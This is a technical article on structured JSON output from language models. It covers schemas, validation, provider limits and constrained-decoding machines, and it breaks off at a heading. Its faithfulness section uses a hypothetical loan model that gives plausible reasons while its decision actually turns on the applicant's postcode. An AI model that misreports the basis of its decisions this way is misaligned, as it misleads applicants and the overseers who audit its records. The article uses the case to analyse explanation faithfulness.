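# Structured output in language models and what it adds to transparency

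## What structured output is and what it might reveal

Structured output means making a language model answer in a fixed, machine-readable form instead of free prose. Companies use it for tasks where a program processes the answer, such as pulling figures out of invoices, filling in medical records, placing orders and calling other software. It also appeals to people who want to know why a model made a decision, because a record with a labeled field for each finding looks easier to inspect than a paragraph. Such a record is easier to parse, but whether it makes the decision easier to understand depends on how the model produces it and what "understand" means.

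### How a model writes

A language model works in tokens, units of text that are often whole words in English and smaller pieces in other languages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German sentence of twelve words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

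$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example using the words "The dog chased" and a toy vocabulary of three tokens. Scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Before converting the scores, the software can divide them by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

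The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the most likely word after "So long and thanks for" is "all", with a probability of 0.44, followed by "the" at 0.33. Once "all" is added, the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The model continues until it produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit (*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, 2025). In ordinary generation, it never goes back to revise a token.

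A language model fills in a form the same way it writes other text. It writes the punctuation, field names and values from left to right, and each value becomes part of the context for the values after it.

### A loan record and its schema

Suppose a lender has a language model read loan applications. The lender's policy is to approve if debt repayments take up less than 36% of income, to deny if they take up more than 45%, and to use judgement in between. For one applicant the model might write this:

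> The payslips match the income on the form. Repayments would be about 41% of that income, which is somewhat high, and the applicant has been in the current job for only five months. I would decline this application.

Asked for a record, it might write this instead:

```json
{
  "income_verified": true,
  "debt_ratio": 0.41,
  "reasons": ["debt ratio on the high side", "five months in current job"],
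  "decision": "deny"
}
```

The loan record is in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text notation that dates from 2001. The internet standard for JSON, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), allows strings, numbers, true, false and null, which can be combined into objects and arrays. An object is a collection of name/value pairs in braces, and an array is an ordered list in square brackets. The loan record is one object with four pairs, and `reasons` holds an array of strings.

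Bray defines an object as unordered, so a program that reads the record can ignore whether `reasons` comes before or after `decision`. But the order matters a good deal for the model that writes the record, because reasons that come after the decision were not in the context when the model made the decision.

JSON also does not define what the names mean. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* leaves that to agreement between the data's producer and consumer. For example, `debt_ratio` could mean repayments over gross income, repayments over net income, or total debt over annual salary, and the JSON does not specify which.

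To fix the shape of the record, the lender writes a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "income_verified": { "type": "boolean" },
    "debt_ratio": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
    "reasons": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
    "decision": { "enum": ["approve", "deny", "refer"] }
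  },
  "required": ["income_verified", "debt_ratio", "reasons", "decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This is JSON Schema, the usual language for defining such structures, and it is itself written in JSON. `type` sets the kind of value, `enum` lists the permitted values, `required` names the fields that must appear, and `additionalProperties: false` forbids any others. Here "refer" means passing the case to a human. IETF's *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* (2026) lists OpenBanking UK and the web standards body W3C among the organisations that cite the language, although it has never been published as a finished internet standard.

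The lender can put the schema in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. The lender can instead use constrained decoding, which at each step rules out every token that would violate the schema. *ClaimDB* (2026) gives the example of a fact-checking field with exactly three possible verdicts.

### Valid and correct

Validity means only that a document conforms to its schema. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of the future standard, describes a schema as a grammar that defines a set of documents. A validator tests whether a given document belongs to that set, and it must use only the schema and the document to decide. It therefore can't check a figure against the applicant's payslip. If the applicant's true ratio is 0.31, a record that gives 0.41 is just as valid as one with the right figure. *What is a schema?*, JSON Schema's introductory guide, says that complicated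 formats are likely to need a second, semantic check in ordinary code.

A record can fit its schema and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the resulting record with a reference answer. Nearly all the records fitted the schema. The best model got 83.0% of values exactly right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, scored 99.3% for passing the schema and 46.9% for matching the whole reference record, with harder schemas counting for more.

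Some of that gap comes from strict marking. "United States" instead of "American" scores zero, and so does a correct list in the wrong order. The test also ran with the models' reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it, and stronger models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date. But some of the errors are real. One record listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", and every validator would pass it.

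*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) studies records more like the loan record. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into records with a `status` field (accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety) and a `reasons` field. With the provider's schema mode on, every record was valid. The strongest model got 81.3% of the orders right and accepted none that it should have stopped. The weakest, with two billion parameters, got 2.0% right and wrongly accepted 41.7% of all orders, including satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. One of the other two models produced a valid record ordering fries with cheese sauce for a customer who wanted no dairy.

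Schema mode helped in some cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised validity from 68.7% to 100% and cut unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. For the strongest model, it made no detectable difference to correctness. Li's score covered the status, the items and the dietary constraints but not the contents of `reasons`, so even a perfect score would not show whether the explanations were any good.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates the effect more clearly by using tool calls, which are a model's instructions for other software to run a function. Two models already wrote valid JSON without the schema, and imposing it changed the accuracy of their calls by 0.000. Where the schema did fix the format, accuracy rose less than validity did. The most likely explanation is that the schema fixed the format of calls whose content was already correct.

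Strictly enforcing a schema can make errors harder for a reviewer to catch. Software detects a malformed record immediately, and the lender can ask the model to try again. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that strict enforcement in small models shifts errors toward wrong answers that fit the schema. Because these answers parse correctly, they don't trigger a retry.

### Four meanings of "transparent"

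A lender who calls the loan record transparent could mean any of these:

- Software can parse the record and compare it with others. The lender can list every denial with a debt ratio under 0.36.
- A reader finds the record plausible. A loan officer looks at the reasons and thinks they make sense.
- The reasons are faithful. They reflect what actually produced the decision.
- An outsider can reconstruct the decision and check it. A regulator with the application, the policy and the record can work out whether "deny" follows.

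Valid output meets most of the requirements for parsing, but comparing records also depends on `debt_ratio` meaning the same thing in each one. Validity helps very little with the other three.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing them is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge relies on it and has no reason to doubt it.

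The loan record can fail in just this way. Every value in it may be true: the payslips match, the debt ratio is 0.41, and the job is five months old. A loan officer would accept it. But suppose someone resubmits the application, changing only the postcode, and the model consistently approves it with the reason "debt ratio within the lender's limits". The ratio may have played some part in the denial, but only the postcode can explain the difference between the two outcomes, and no field mentions it. The original record was valid, factually correct and plausible, but unfaithful. A record that gave "applicant's postcode" as its reason would have been more faithful, and useful because it would have exposed an unacceptable basis for the decision.

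Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings apply directly to records. The first is that human readers cannot certify that an explanation is faithful, because their approval measures how plausible it is. Showing that people work better with the explanations doesn't certify faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The second warning is against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree, such as whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

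*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory from causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided, even if the model wrote it afterwards. Causal faithfulness also requires the decision to depend on the written reasons, so the model must at least write them first. A loan record with `decision` at the top cannot be causally faithful, however accurate its reasons are.

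Reconstruction in some cases needs no faithfulness at all. If the applicant's ratio were 0.52, the policy would require a denial, and a regulator could confirm that by arithmetic, whatever had happened inside the model. At the actual ratio of 0.41, the policy leaves room for judgement, and the record doesn't contain enough to repeat that judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test that would expose this, called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation but not the model, and try to predict its decision. A reader who saw the loan record without its last line could reasonably guess either "deny" or "refer".

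### The case for structure and the case against

A lender can analyze ten thousand structured records more easily than ten thousand paragraphs. It can count how often each reason appears, find pairs of applicants with similar ratios but different outcomes, or change one entry and run the model again. If a paragraph doesn't mention income, the reader has to guess whether anybody checked it. Requiring an `income_verified` field ensures that there is always an answer, though the model may have invented it.

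*Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) offers some evidence that this is useful. The researchers trained a model to write its reasoning steps in a partly fixed format, then ran checks on those steps, mainly in medical calculations. The checks identified meaningful classes of likely errors. A second method learned what reasoning normally looks like from a collection of these traces and flagged the least typical ones as suspect. Both methods look for faults in the written reasoning, which are worth finding whether or not that reasoning matches the model's underlying computation.

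*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) goes further, proposing to put language models inside structured decision procedures that "inherently yield explanations", such as a table that scores each option against each criterion. For the loan, the table would rate approve, deny and refer on income, debt and job history. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020, about other methods, that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it.

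The case against structured output as an aid to transparency is that a schema constrains what the model writes but not the computation that produces its decision. A schema with a `reasons` field guarantees that the field will contain something, but not that its contents influenced the next token or that a factor missing from the list had no influence. The structure may even do harm. Singh and colleagues argue that invented values are harder to spot inside JSON fields than in free text because they look structurally right.

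*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether extra structured fields help to verify a model's answer. Its models classified texts as positive or negative about a particular person or thing, and returned an explanation and several structured fields along with each label. The paper found no reliable gain from the extra fields, but this was a small pilot on one task, and the paper does not conclude that such fields never help. It measured whether the labels were correct, which is separate from whether the explanations were faithful.

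Free prose has the same weakness. The applicant who gets the paragraph knows no more about the postcode than the one who gets the record, so the objection is a reason not to trust either as an explanation, but it gives no reason to prefer the paragraph. The record's advantage is that someone can edit `reasons`, leave the application unchanged, and see whether `decision` changes.

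## Choosing how strictly to enforce a format

The lender needs every record in the same format before anyone can edit `reasons` and rerun the model. Developers have six common ways to get this, ranging from a request in the prompt to software that blocks any token that would break the format. A method can fail by producing text that doesn't parse or fit the schema, a refusal, a record cut off at the token limit, or a valid record with the wrong contents. Stricter enforcement mostly gets rid of malformed text but does little about the other three failures.

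### Asking in the prompt

The simplest method is to paste the schema into the prompt and ask for JSON only. This works with any model and requires only some extra tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will follow the schema. The GDELT Project, in *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output*, describes trying it on news stories with Google's Gemini. With some versions of the prompt, as many as half the JSON objects were invalid, and a growing library of cleanup routines couldn't repair enough of them. The project then switched to an enforced schema, and the output became nearly flawless.

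Newer models still fail this way. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and three versions of GPT-5.6. In each run, a model answered a question in three steps, with a separate schema in the prompt for each step. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed validation. The attempts include retries, so the models and questions that failed most count most heavily in that rate.

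The most common failure, with 681 cases, was JSON inside a Markdown code fence, the marks that make text display as code. A strict parser rejects those marks. When Verma stripped the fences, only 48.0% of these records passed. The rest also broke a rule of the schema, usually a limit on length. Other failures came from sensible answers. One schema required identifiers to start with a lowercase letter, but a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue` for an entity named after its street address.

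### Validating and retrying

The lender can run a validator on each finished record and, if the record fails, send the error message back to the model and ask again. The lender never accepts an invalid record this way, but it may run out of retries and have no record. Retrying also takes extra calls to the model. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts to get through Verma's three steps, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

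Error messages can also mislead. When a record is both fenced and too long, the parser reports only that the text isn't JSON, so the model doesn't receive the length error until it has removed the fence.

The big advantage of a validator is that it can apply any rule the lender can write in code, such as checking that a count matches the length of a list, or that `decision` is "deny" whenever `debt_ratio` is above 0.45. Verma points out that such custom checks have no counterpart in JSON Schema, so a pipeline that relies on them still needs a validator even when a stricter method controls the format.

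When a format error triggers a retry, the model writes the whole record again, so the decision can change along with the formatting. If the first attempt was a badly formatted "refer" and the second a well-formatted "deny", and the lender keeps only the second, later readers won't see the evidence that the case was close.

### JSON mode and function calling

JSON mode makes the model's output parse as JSON. It doesn't require any particular fields, so `{"answer": "no"}` would pass even if the application needed a loan record. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, the prompt must still include an instruction to write JSON. Otherwise the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. JSON allows whitespace between its elements, so blocking invalid JSON doesn't prevent this. For models that support full schema enforcement, OpenAI recommends it over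 JSON mode.

In function calling, the lender describes a function, such as `record_decision`, with a schema for its inputs, and the model writes a call to it. This suits cases where the answer should trigger an action. With OpenAI's models, JSON mode is always on during function calling, so the inputs parse as JSON, but they are sure to match the schema only if the developer also sets `strict` to true. Anthropic offers the same setting.

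Even with strict schema enforcement, a model can make the wrong call or only one of two calls that the task needs. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a task that required a web search and an email. The model called only the search function. Enforcing the schema didn't change this because the schema required only one or more calls.

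### Training the model to follow schemas

Developers can also train a model on examples of schemas and matching records. Training is hard to rank by strictness because it makes valid output more likely without ruling out invalid output. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) note in *JSONSchemaBench* that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models to follow JSON schemas. The researchers tested a one-billion-parameter model from the next release, Llama 3.2, with two worked examples in the prompt and no enforcement. It wrote valid records for 90% of simple function-call schemas, 38% of medium-sized schemas from GitHub and 13% of hard ones. Today's large models would do much better, but most of their failures would probably still be on complicated schemas.

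Anthropic's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, advises developers with many tools to enforce schemas only where a violation would cause real problems, and to rely on Claude's training for simpler tools. For fine-tuned models, OpenAI doesn't support `minimum`, `pattern` and several other keywords, so a lender that fine-tuned a model on its past decisions couldn't use the loan schema as written.

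### Constrained decoding

At each step of constrained decoding, the software computes a mask that marks which tokens are allowed. If the software implements the whole schema correctly and the model finishes the record, the record will be valid.

The effect of enforcement on speed depends heavily on the software. Geng and colleagues timed several free tools with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which took about 16 milliseconds per token without enforcement. Outlines typically needed 3.5 to 8 seconds to prepare a schema and then 30 to 47 milliseconds per token. Guidance needed almost no preparation and took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, because it skips the model wherever the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as a field name. In Chavan's tests, a third tool, XGrammar, prepared schemas in 4 to 8 milliseconds.

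### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google guarantee

All three companies include schema enforcement in their services. Anthropic was the last to add it, with a public beta in November 2025 and a general release in February 2026 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). OpenAI promises that responses will always follow the schema, and Anthropic promises "always valid" output, but both list exceptions.

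Each company supports only part of JSON Schema. The loan schema sets a minimum of zero for `debt_ratio`. OpenAI supports `minimum`, and so does Google, according to Google's *Structured outputs*. Anthropic's service returns an error, so the lender would have to remove the minimum and check for negative ratios in its own code. Anthropic also rejects schemas that limit the length of strings or are recursive, meaning that a structure can contain copies of itself. OpenAI requires every field to be mandatory, forbids extra fields, and allows at most 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting. It also returns an error if a schema is unsupported. Google warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

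Some of these limits affect whether the model can record that a figure is missing. The lender wants the model to write null, an escape value, when it can't find a figure, instead of making one up. OpenAI recommends this for fields that may be blank. But Anthropic allows only 16 fields per request to accept more than one type, and a field that accepts "a number or null" counts toward that limit. A form with twenty findings couldn't offer null for all of them, so the lender would have to split the form or find another way to mark a blank.

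Anthropic has three more rules that matter for a record meant to explain a decision:

- The model writes mandatory fields before optional ones, whatever the order in the schema. If the lender made `reasons` optional, the model would write `decision` first.
- A field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead.
- Schema enforcement doesn't work together with Anthropic's citations feature, which ties statements to passages in the source documents. A lender that wants each finding linked to a line of the payslip has to add its own field for that.

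Refusals don't have to follow the schema at any of the three companies, and they are easy to miss. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field, which a program has to check because the example in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* still marks the response as having stopped normally. Anthropic marks the stop as a refusal, but returns the same status code as for a success and charges for the tokens. Google Cloud lists a safety stop for Gemini, and the content comes back empty if filters block the output while it is streaming. The lender's software must treat all of these as "no decision", so that an applicant doesn't lose a loan because a filter reacted to something in a bank statement.

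Reaching the token limit also breaks the guarantee. OpenAI and Google label the response as incomplete, while Anthropic reports that the response reached the maximum and suggests retrying with a higher limit. For very long outputs from Gemini 4 models, Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* describes a code that the developer can send back to resume where the model stopped. A cut-off loan record would most likely be missing `decision`, because that field comes last.

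One exception is capitalization. Anthropic doesn't guarantee it for values from a fixed list, and changes come with no warning. They mostly affect a word that follows a space, so "approve" is probably safe, but "insufficient evidence" could come back as "insufficient Evidence", and a program that looks for the exact text would miss it. Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing values.

### How many real schemas the tools can enforce

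A guarantee is worth little if the software can't handle the schema. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six systems on most of them. They separated two measures. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a system accepts without an error, and empirical coverage is the share for which it actually produced a valid record. Dividing one by the other shows how far to trust a system that has accepted a schema:

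$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{\text{empirical coverage}}{\text{declared coverage}}$$

The results for the function-call schemas and for the hard GitHub schemas were very different:

| System | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard GitHub: accepted | Hard GitHub: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
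| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

On the hard schemas, XGrammar accepted 69% and produced valid records for 28%, a compliance rate of 41%. OpenAI accepted only 9% but produced valid records for all of them. OpenAI's behavior is easier for a lender to manage, because an error on the first day is better than invalid records later. Gemini handled 86% of the function-call schemas and under 1% of the hard ones.

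These figures date from January 2025 and are too old to guide a purchase now. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced much wider schema support that November. The comparison was also uneven, since the free tools ran on a one-billion-parameter model and the companies used their own models. Outlines failed on many schemas because it ran out of time. The test allowed 40 seconds to prepare a schema and another 40 to write the record.

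A tool can pass on one record without enforcing the whole schema, so Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has valid and invalid examples in 45 categories. A tool is under-constrained if it lets an invalid document through, and over-constrained if it blocks a valid one. XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. But Guidance failed to prepare at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

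A validator run afterwards will catch errors that a tool allows by being too loose, but errors caused by a tool that is too strict are harder to notice. If a tool wrongly blocks null, the model has to write a number, and the record passes validation with no sign that the model would otherwise have left the field blank. The lender can look for this problem by testing whether the tool accepts sample records that should pass.

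*Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a case study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, questions whether constrained decoding is worthwhile. On 9,558 real schemas, popular constrained decoding tools covered as little as 50%. Letting the model write freely, validating the result and feeding back the errors reached 95%, usually adding one to three seconds per schema. The tools fall short partly because they rely on context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets but can't in general compare distant parts of a document, as many real schemas require. They also struggle when tokens cross the boundaries between pieces of JSON, and when a schema produces too many possible states to track.

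The 95% figure is good evidence for keeping a validator, but models have seen a great deal of JSON Schema in training, according to the study, so they might do worse with a less familiar format. A 95% rate also leaves one schema in twenty without a valid record. For a short, fixed schema like the lender's, which a good tool can enforce completely, constrained decoding avoids most of the retries. The result matters more to someone who has to handle whatever schemas customers send.

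### Valid records with wrong contents

Where enforcement works, the output can still contain wrong content, as Li found with the restaurant orders. Chavan tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Without enforcement, two models produced valid output on 11 tasks, two on 13 and one on all 14. With either Outlines or XGrammar, all five produced valid output on every task. The tasks were hand-written and much easier than the hard GitHub schemas.

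Enforcing the format also fixed some wrong answers. On a receipt, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With enforcement, they wrote the correct numbers, and their score on that task went from zero to full marks. But enforcement can make an empty answer look complete. When the one-billion-parameter Llama model did the search-and-email task with XGrammar, it got a perfect score for making both calls and filling in every input, even though the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

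The loan schema has the same weakness. It requires `reasons` to be a list of strings, so it accepts a list containing "1." or an empty list. Google tells developers to validate the values and to plan for output that fits the schema but is wrong. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema.

### A model that only makes choices

Jev, a model announced in September 2026, enforces format as strictly as possible. It only picks from options that the user supplies and writes no text. Goedecke (2026) reports in *Jev means structured output is interesting again* that it responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, fast enough to play the video game Doom. It is this fast because it answers many questions in a single pass instead of writing a record token by token.

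Jev's developers describe it as immune to hallucination. Goedecke calls this "a semantic dodge", since a model that can't invent a color can still pick "red" for the sky. Goedecke also suspects that an ordinary model could do much the same if a developer wrote the start of the record, up to the decision field, and had the model produce one token from the permitted choices.

A lender using Jev would get a correctly formatted "deny" with no reasons. It could ask "is the income verified?" in the same request, but because Jev answers questions in parallel, that answer couldn't affect the decision. The lender could, however, quickly change the postcode and ask again to see whether the decision changes.

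### Matching needs to options

For the loan record, the lender should use constrained decoding for the shape and a validator for its own rules. Other needs point to other choices:

| Need | Option | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out a task while a person reads every answer | Ask in the prompt | Anything, including text that doesn't parse |
| Rules that compare fields or consult other data | Validate and retry | Extra calls, no valid record, decisions that change between attempts |
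| JSON whose fields nobody can specify in advance | JSON mode | Missing or unexpected fields |
| An answer that sets off an action | Function calling with strict schemas | A missing call, or the wrong one |
| An unusual format that a model keeps getting wrong | Training, plus a validator | Failures on complicated schemas |
| Many records with one fixed schema | Constrained decoding, plus a validator | Refusals, cut-off records, wrong values |
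| Complicated schemas that the provider rejects | A simpler schema, with the remaining rules in a validator | More retries |
| Very fast choices from a short list | Jev, or one token from an ordinary model | A wrong choice with no reasons to inspect |

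## Turning a schema into rules for each token

A schema describes a finished record, but constrained decoding has to judge a record that the model is still writing. A token passes if the record could still turn out valid after it. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, put this formally. If $x$ is the text so far, $V$ is the vocabulary and $L$ is the set of all valid records, the allowed tokens are

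$$c(x) = \{\, v \in V : xvy \in L \text{ for some } y \,\}$$

where $y$ is any ending that completes the record. After `"decision": "de`, the token `ny` passes, because adding `"}` would finish the loan record. The token `rove` fails, because no ending can rescue "derove".

### The decoding loop

The software can't try every possible ending, so it first compiles the schema into a machine with a number of states. Each state stands for a position in the form, such as "inside the decision field, after `de`". The rest is a loop:

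```
machine = compile(schema, vocabulary)
state   = machine.start
output  = []

repeat:
    scores = model(prompt + output)
    mask   = machine.allowed_tokens(state)
    for each token t in vocabulary:
        if t is not in mask:
            scores[t] = -infinity
    t = sample(softmax(scores))
    if t is the end-of-sequence token:
        stop
    append t to output
    state = machine.advance(state, t)
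```

Minus infinity works because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero. If $m_i$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{z_j}}$$

The allowed tokens keep their odds relative to each other at that step, although masking can still distort the odds of whole answers.

This loop suits models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once. According to *DConstrain* (2026), they need more than a yes-or-no mask because the software has to track where each candidate token would lead.

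### Ten tokens and three decisions

Suppose the model has written the loan record as far as `"decision": "` and its whole vocabulary is these ten tokens:

`app`, `rove`, `re`, `fer`, `de`, `ny`, `deny`, `maybe`, `"`, `ny"`

The schema allows "approve", "deny" and "refer", followed by a closing quotation mark. The machine for this part of the form looks like this:

```
      +--app--> [1] --rove--+
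      |                     |
      +--re---> [2] --fer---+
      |                     |
[0] --+--deny---------------+--> [4] --"--+
      |                     |             |
      +--de---> [3] --ny----+             +--> [5]
                 |                        |
                 +--ny"-------------------+
```

This is a finite-state machine, which means that it has a fixed number of states and remembers nothing except which one it is in. The mask at each state is the list of arrows leading out of it:

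| State | Text of the value so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | `app`, `re`, `de`, `deny` |
| 1 | app | `rove` |
| 2 | re | `fer` |
| 3 | de | `ny`, `ny"` |
| 4 | approve, refer or deny | `"` |
| 5 | the value and its closing quotation mark | whatever the rest of the record needs |

Suppose that at state 0 the model gives `maybe` a score of 3.0, `deny` 2.0, `app` 1.0, `de` 0.5 and `re` 0, with the other five tokens too low to matter. Without a mask, `maybe` would have a probability of 61%. The mask removes it, and the remaining probabilities become 58% for `deny`, 21% for `app`, 13% for `de` and 8% for `re`. If the software draws `deny`, the machine moves to state 4, where the quotation mark is the only allowed token and is chosen whatever the model's scores are.

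The finished record contains "deny" but doesn't show that `maybe` was the model's highest-scoring next token, which a loan officer might well have wanted to know. The software briefly holds the original scores, so a lender that runs its own model could log them before applying the mask.

### Two spellings of "deny"

The model can write "deny" as one token or as `de` followed by `ny`. Moskal, Nori and colleagues explain in *LLGuidance* that real vocabularies offer more choices because they also include every individual byte as a token. If every piece of "deny" were a token, there would be eight ways to write it, and all eight would look identical in the finished record.

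A token can also cross the boundary between two units of the schema. The word "deny" and the quotation mark after it are separate units, but the token `ny"` contains the end of one and all of the other. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this token misalignment and describes it as the main source of complexity in building these systems. Misalignment is common in practice. For example, the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models has a token made up of a period, a quotation mark, a closing bracket and a comma.

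A developer might be tempted to ban any token that crosses a boundary. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, show how this can change the answer. Their model is choosing between two function calls, `foo(123)` and `bar(456)`, and each call has two spellings:

| Call | Spelling that crosses a boundary | Spelling that doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
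| `foo(123)` | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| `bar(456)` | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

When every spelling is available, `foo(123)` is the better answer. If the software bans tokens that cross boundaries, `bar(456)` leads by 0.3 to 0.2. Both calls are valid, so a validator would accept either one. These numbers are made up, but *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) measured the effect on real tasks and found that misalignment can lower accuracy significantly.

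The choice of spelling also affects what comes later, because the model reads its earlier output as tokens rather than letters. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes a case where a model working under a mask wrote four separate spaces and split "house" into three tokens. It then kept using short tokens and used about 40% more tokens overall. The first choice depended on a gap of only 0.25 between two scores, so a different software setup with slightly different rounding produced the usual spelling from the start. Values written after that point can differ too. A lender that reruns an old application on new equipment might therefore get a different record, even with the same model and schema and a temperature of zero.

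### Working out the masks in advance

The obvious way to compute a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary at every step. That means about 50,000 tests per step for GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, noticed that in a finite-state machine the mask depends only on the current state. The software can therefore compute the mask for every state once, before the model writes anything, and store the results in an index, which is the method Outlines uses.

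To build the index, the software starts with a machine that reads one character at a time. For the decision field, that machine has sixteen states, one for each partly written word plus a few for the start and end. The software tries every token from every state, and if the machine can read the whole token, the software adds it to that state's list. The machine can read `ny` only from the state after "de". From the start, it can read the "r" of `rove` as the beginning of "refer", but it fails on the "o", so `rove` is listed only for the state after "app". The machine can't read `maybe` from any state, so that token never appears in the index.

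The software also has to check which state a token leads to. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* defines an allowed token as one that leads to a live state, from which the machine can still reach an acceptable ending. Without that condition, the model could follow the rules and still end up with no legal way to finish.

Once the index exists, finding a mask takes about the same time whatever the size of the vocabulary. But building the index takes time, and storing it takes memory. In 2024, Koo and colleagues timed an early version of Outlines with Gemma's vocabulary. It took tens of seconds to prepare a JSON schema, then tens of microseconds (millionths of a second) for each step.

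Koo and colleagues cut the preparation to a few milliseconds by treating the vocabulary as a machine too. This machine reads tokens and outputs their characters, and standard algorithms can join it to the schema's machine. The combined machine reads tokens directly and accepts every spelling of a valid text, including spellings that cross boundaries. In their test, the share of answers that fitted the schema rose from 9% to 100% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma and from 65% to 100% for the seven-billion-parameter one.

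### Why nested objects need a stack

A finite-state machine is enough for the loan record. Koo and colleagues point out that the records a particular schema allows usually form a regular language, the kind such machines can handle, because the schema limits how deep the nesting goes. Recursive schemas are the exception.

Suppose the lender adds a form for guarantors, people who promise to repay the loan if the applicant can't. A guarantor may have a guarantor of their own, and so on without limit:

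```json
{"name": "Ana", "guarantor": {"name": "Ben", "guarantor": {"name": "Cy"}}}
```

After "Cy", three objects are open and the record needs three closing braces. A finite-state machine would need a separate state for each number of open objects, so it can't handle unlimited nesting. The lender could cap the depth, as Koo and colleagues did in one version of their system, but the machine would then need a copy of the form for each level.

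The alternative is a pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack. When the model opens an object, the machine puts a note on top of the stack recording where to continue afterwards. When the model closes the object, the machine removes the top note and continues from the place it records. The rules for the form now need to be written only once, as a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that can refer to each other and to themselves.

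The simple index doesn't work with a stack. Many vocabularies have a token for two closing braces, `}}`. The mask should allow it after "Ben", when two objects are open, but forbid it after "Ana", when only one is. The position within the form is the same in both cases, just after a name, and only the stack differs. The software can't store a mask for every possible stack, because the stack can grow without limit.

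### XGrammar and the tokens that depend on the stack

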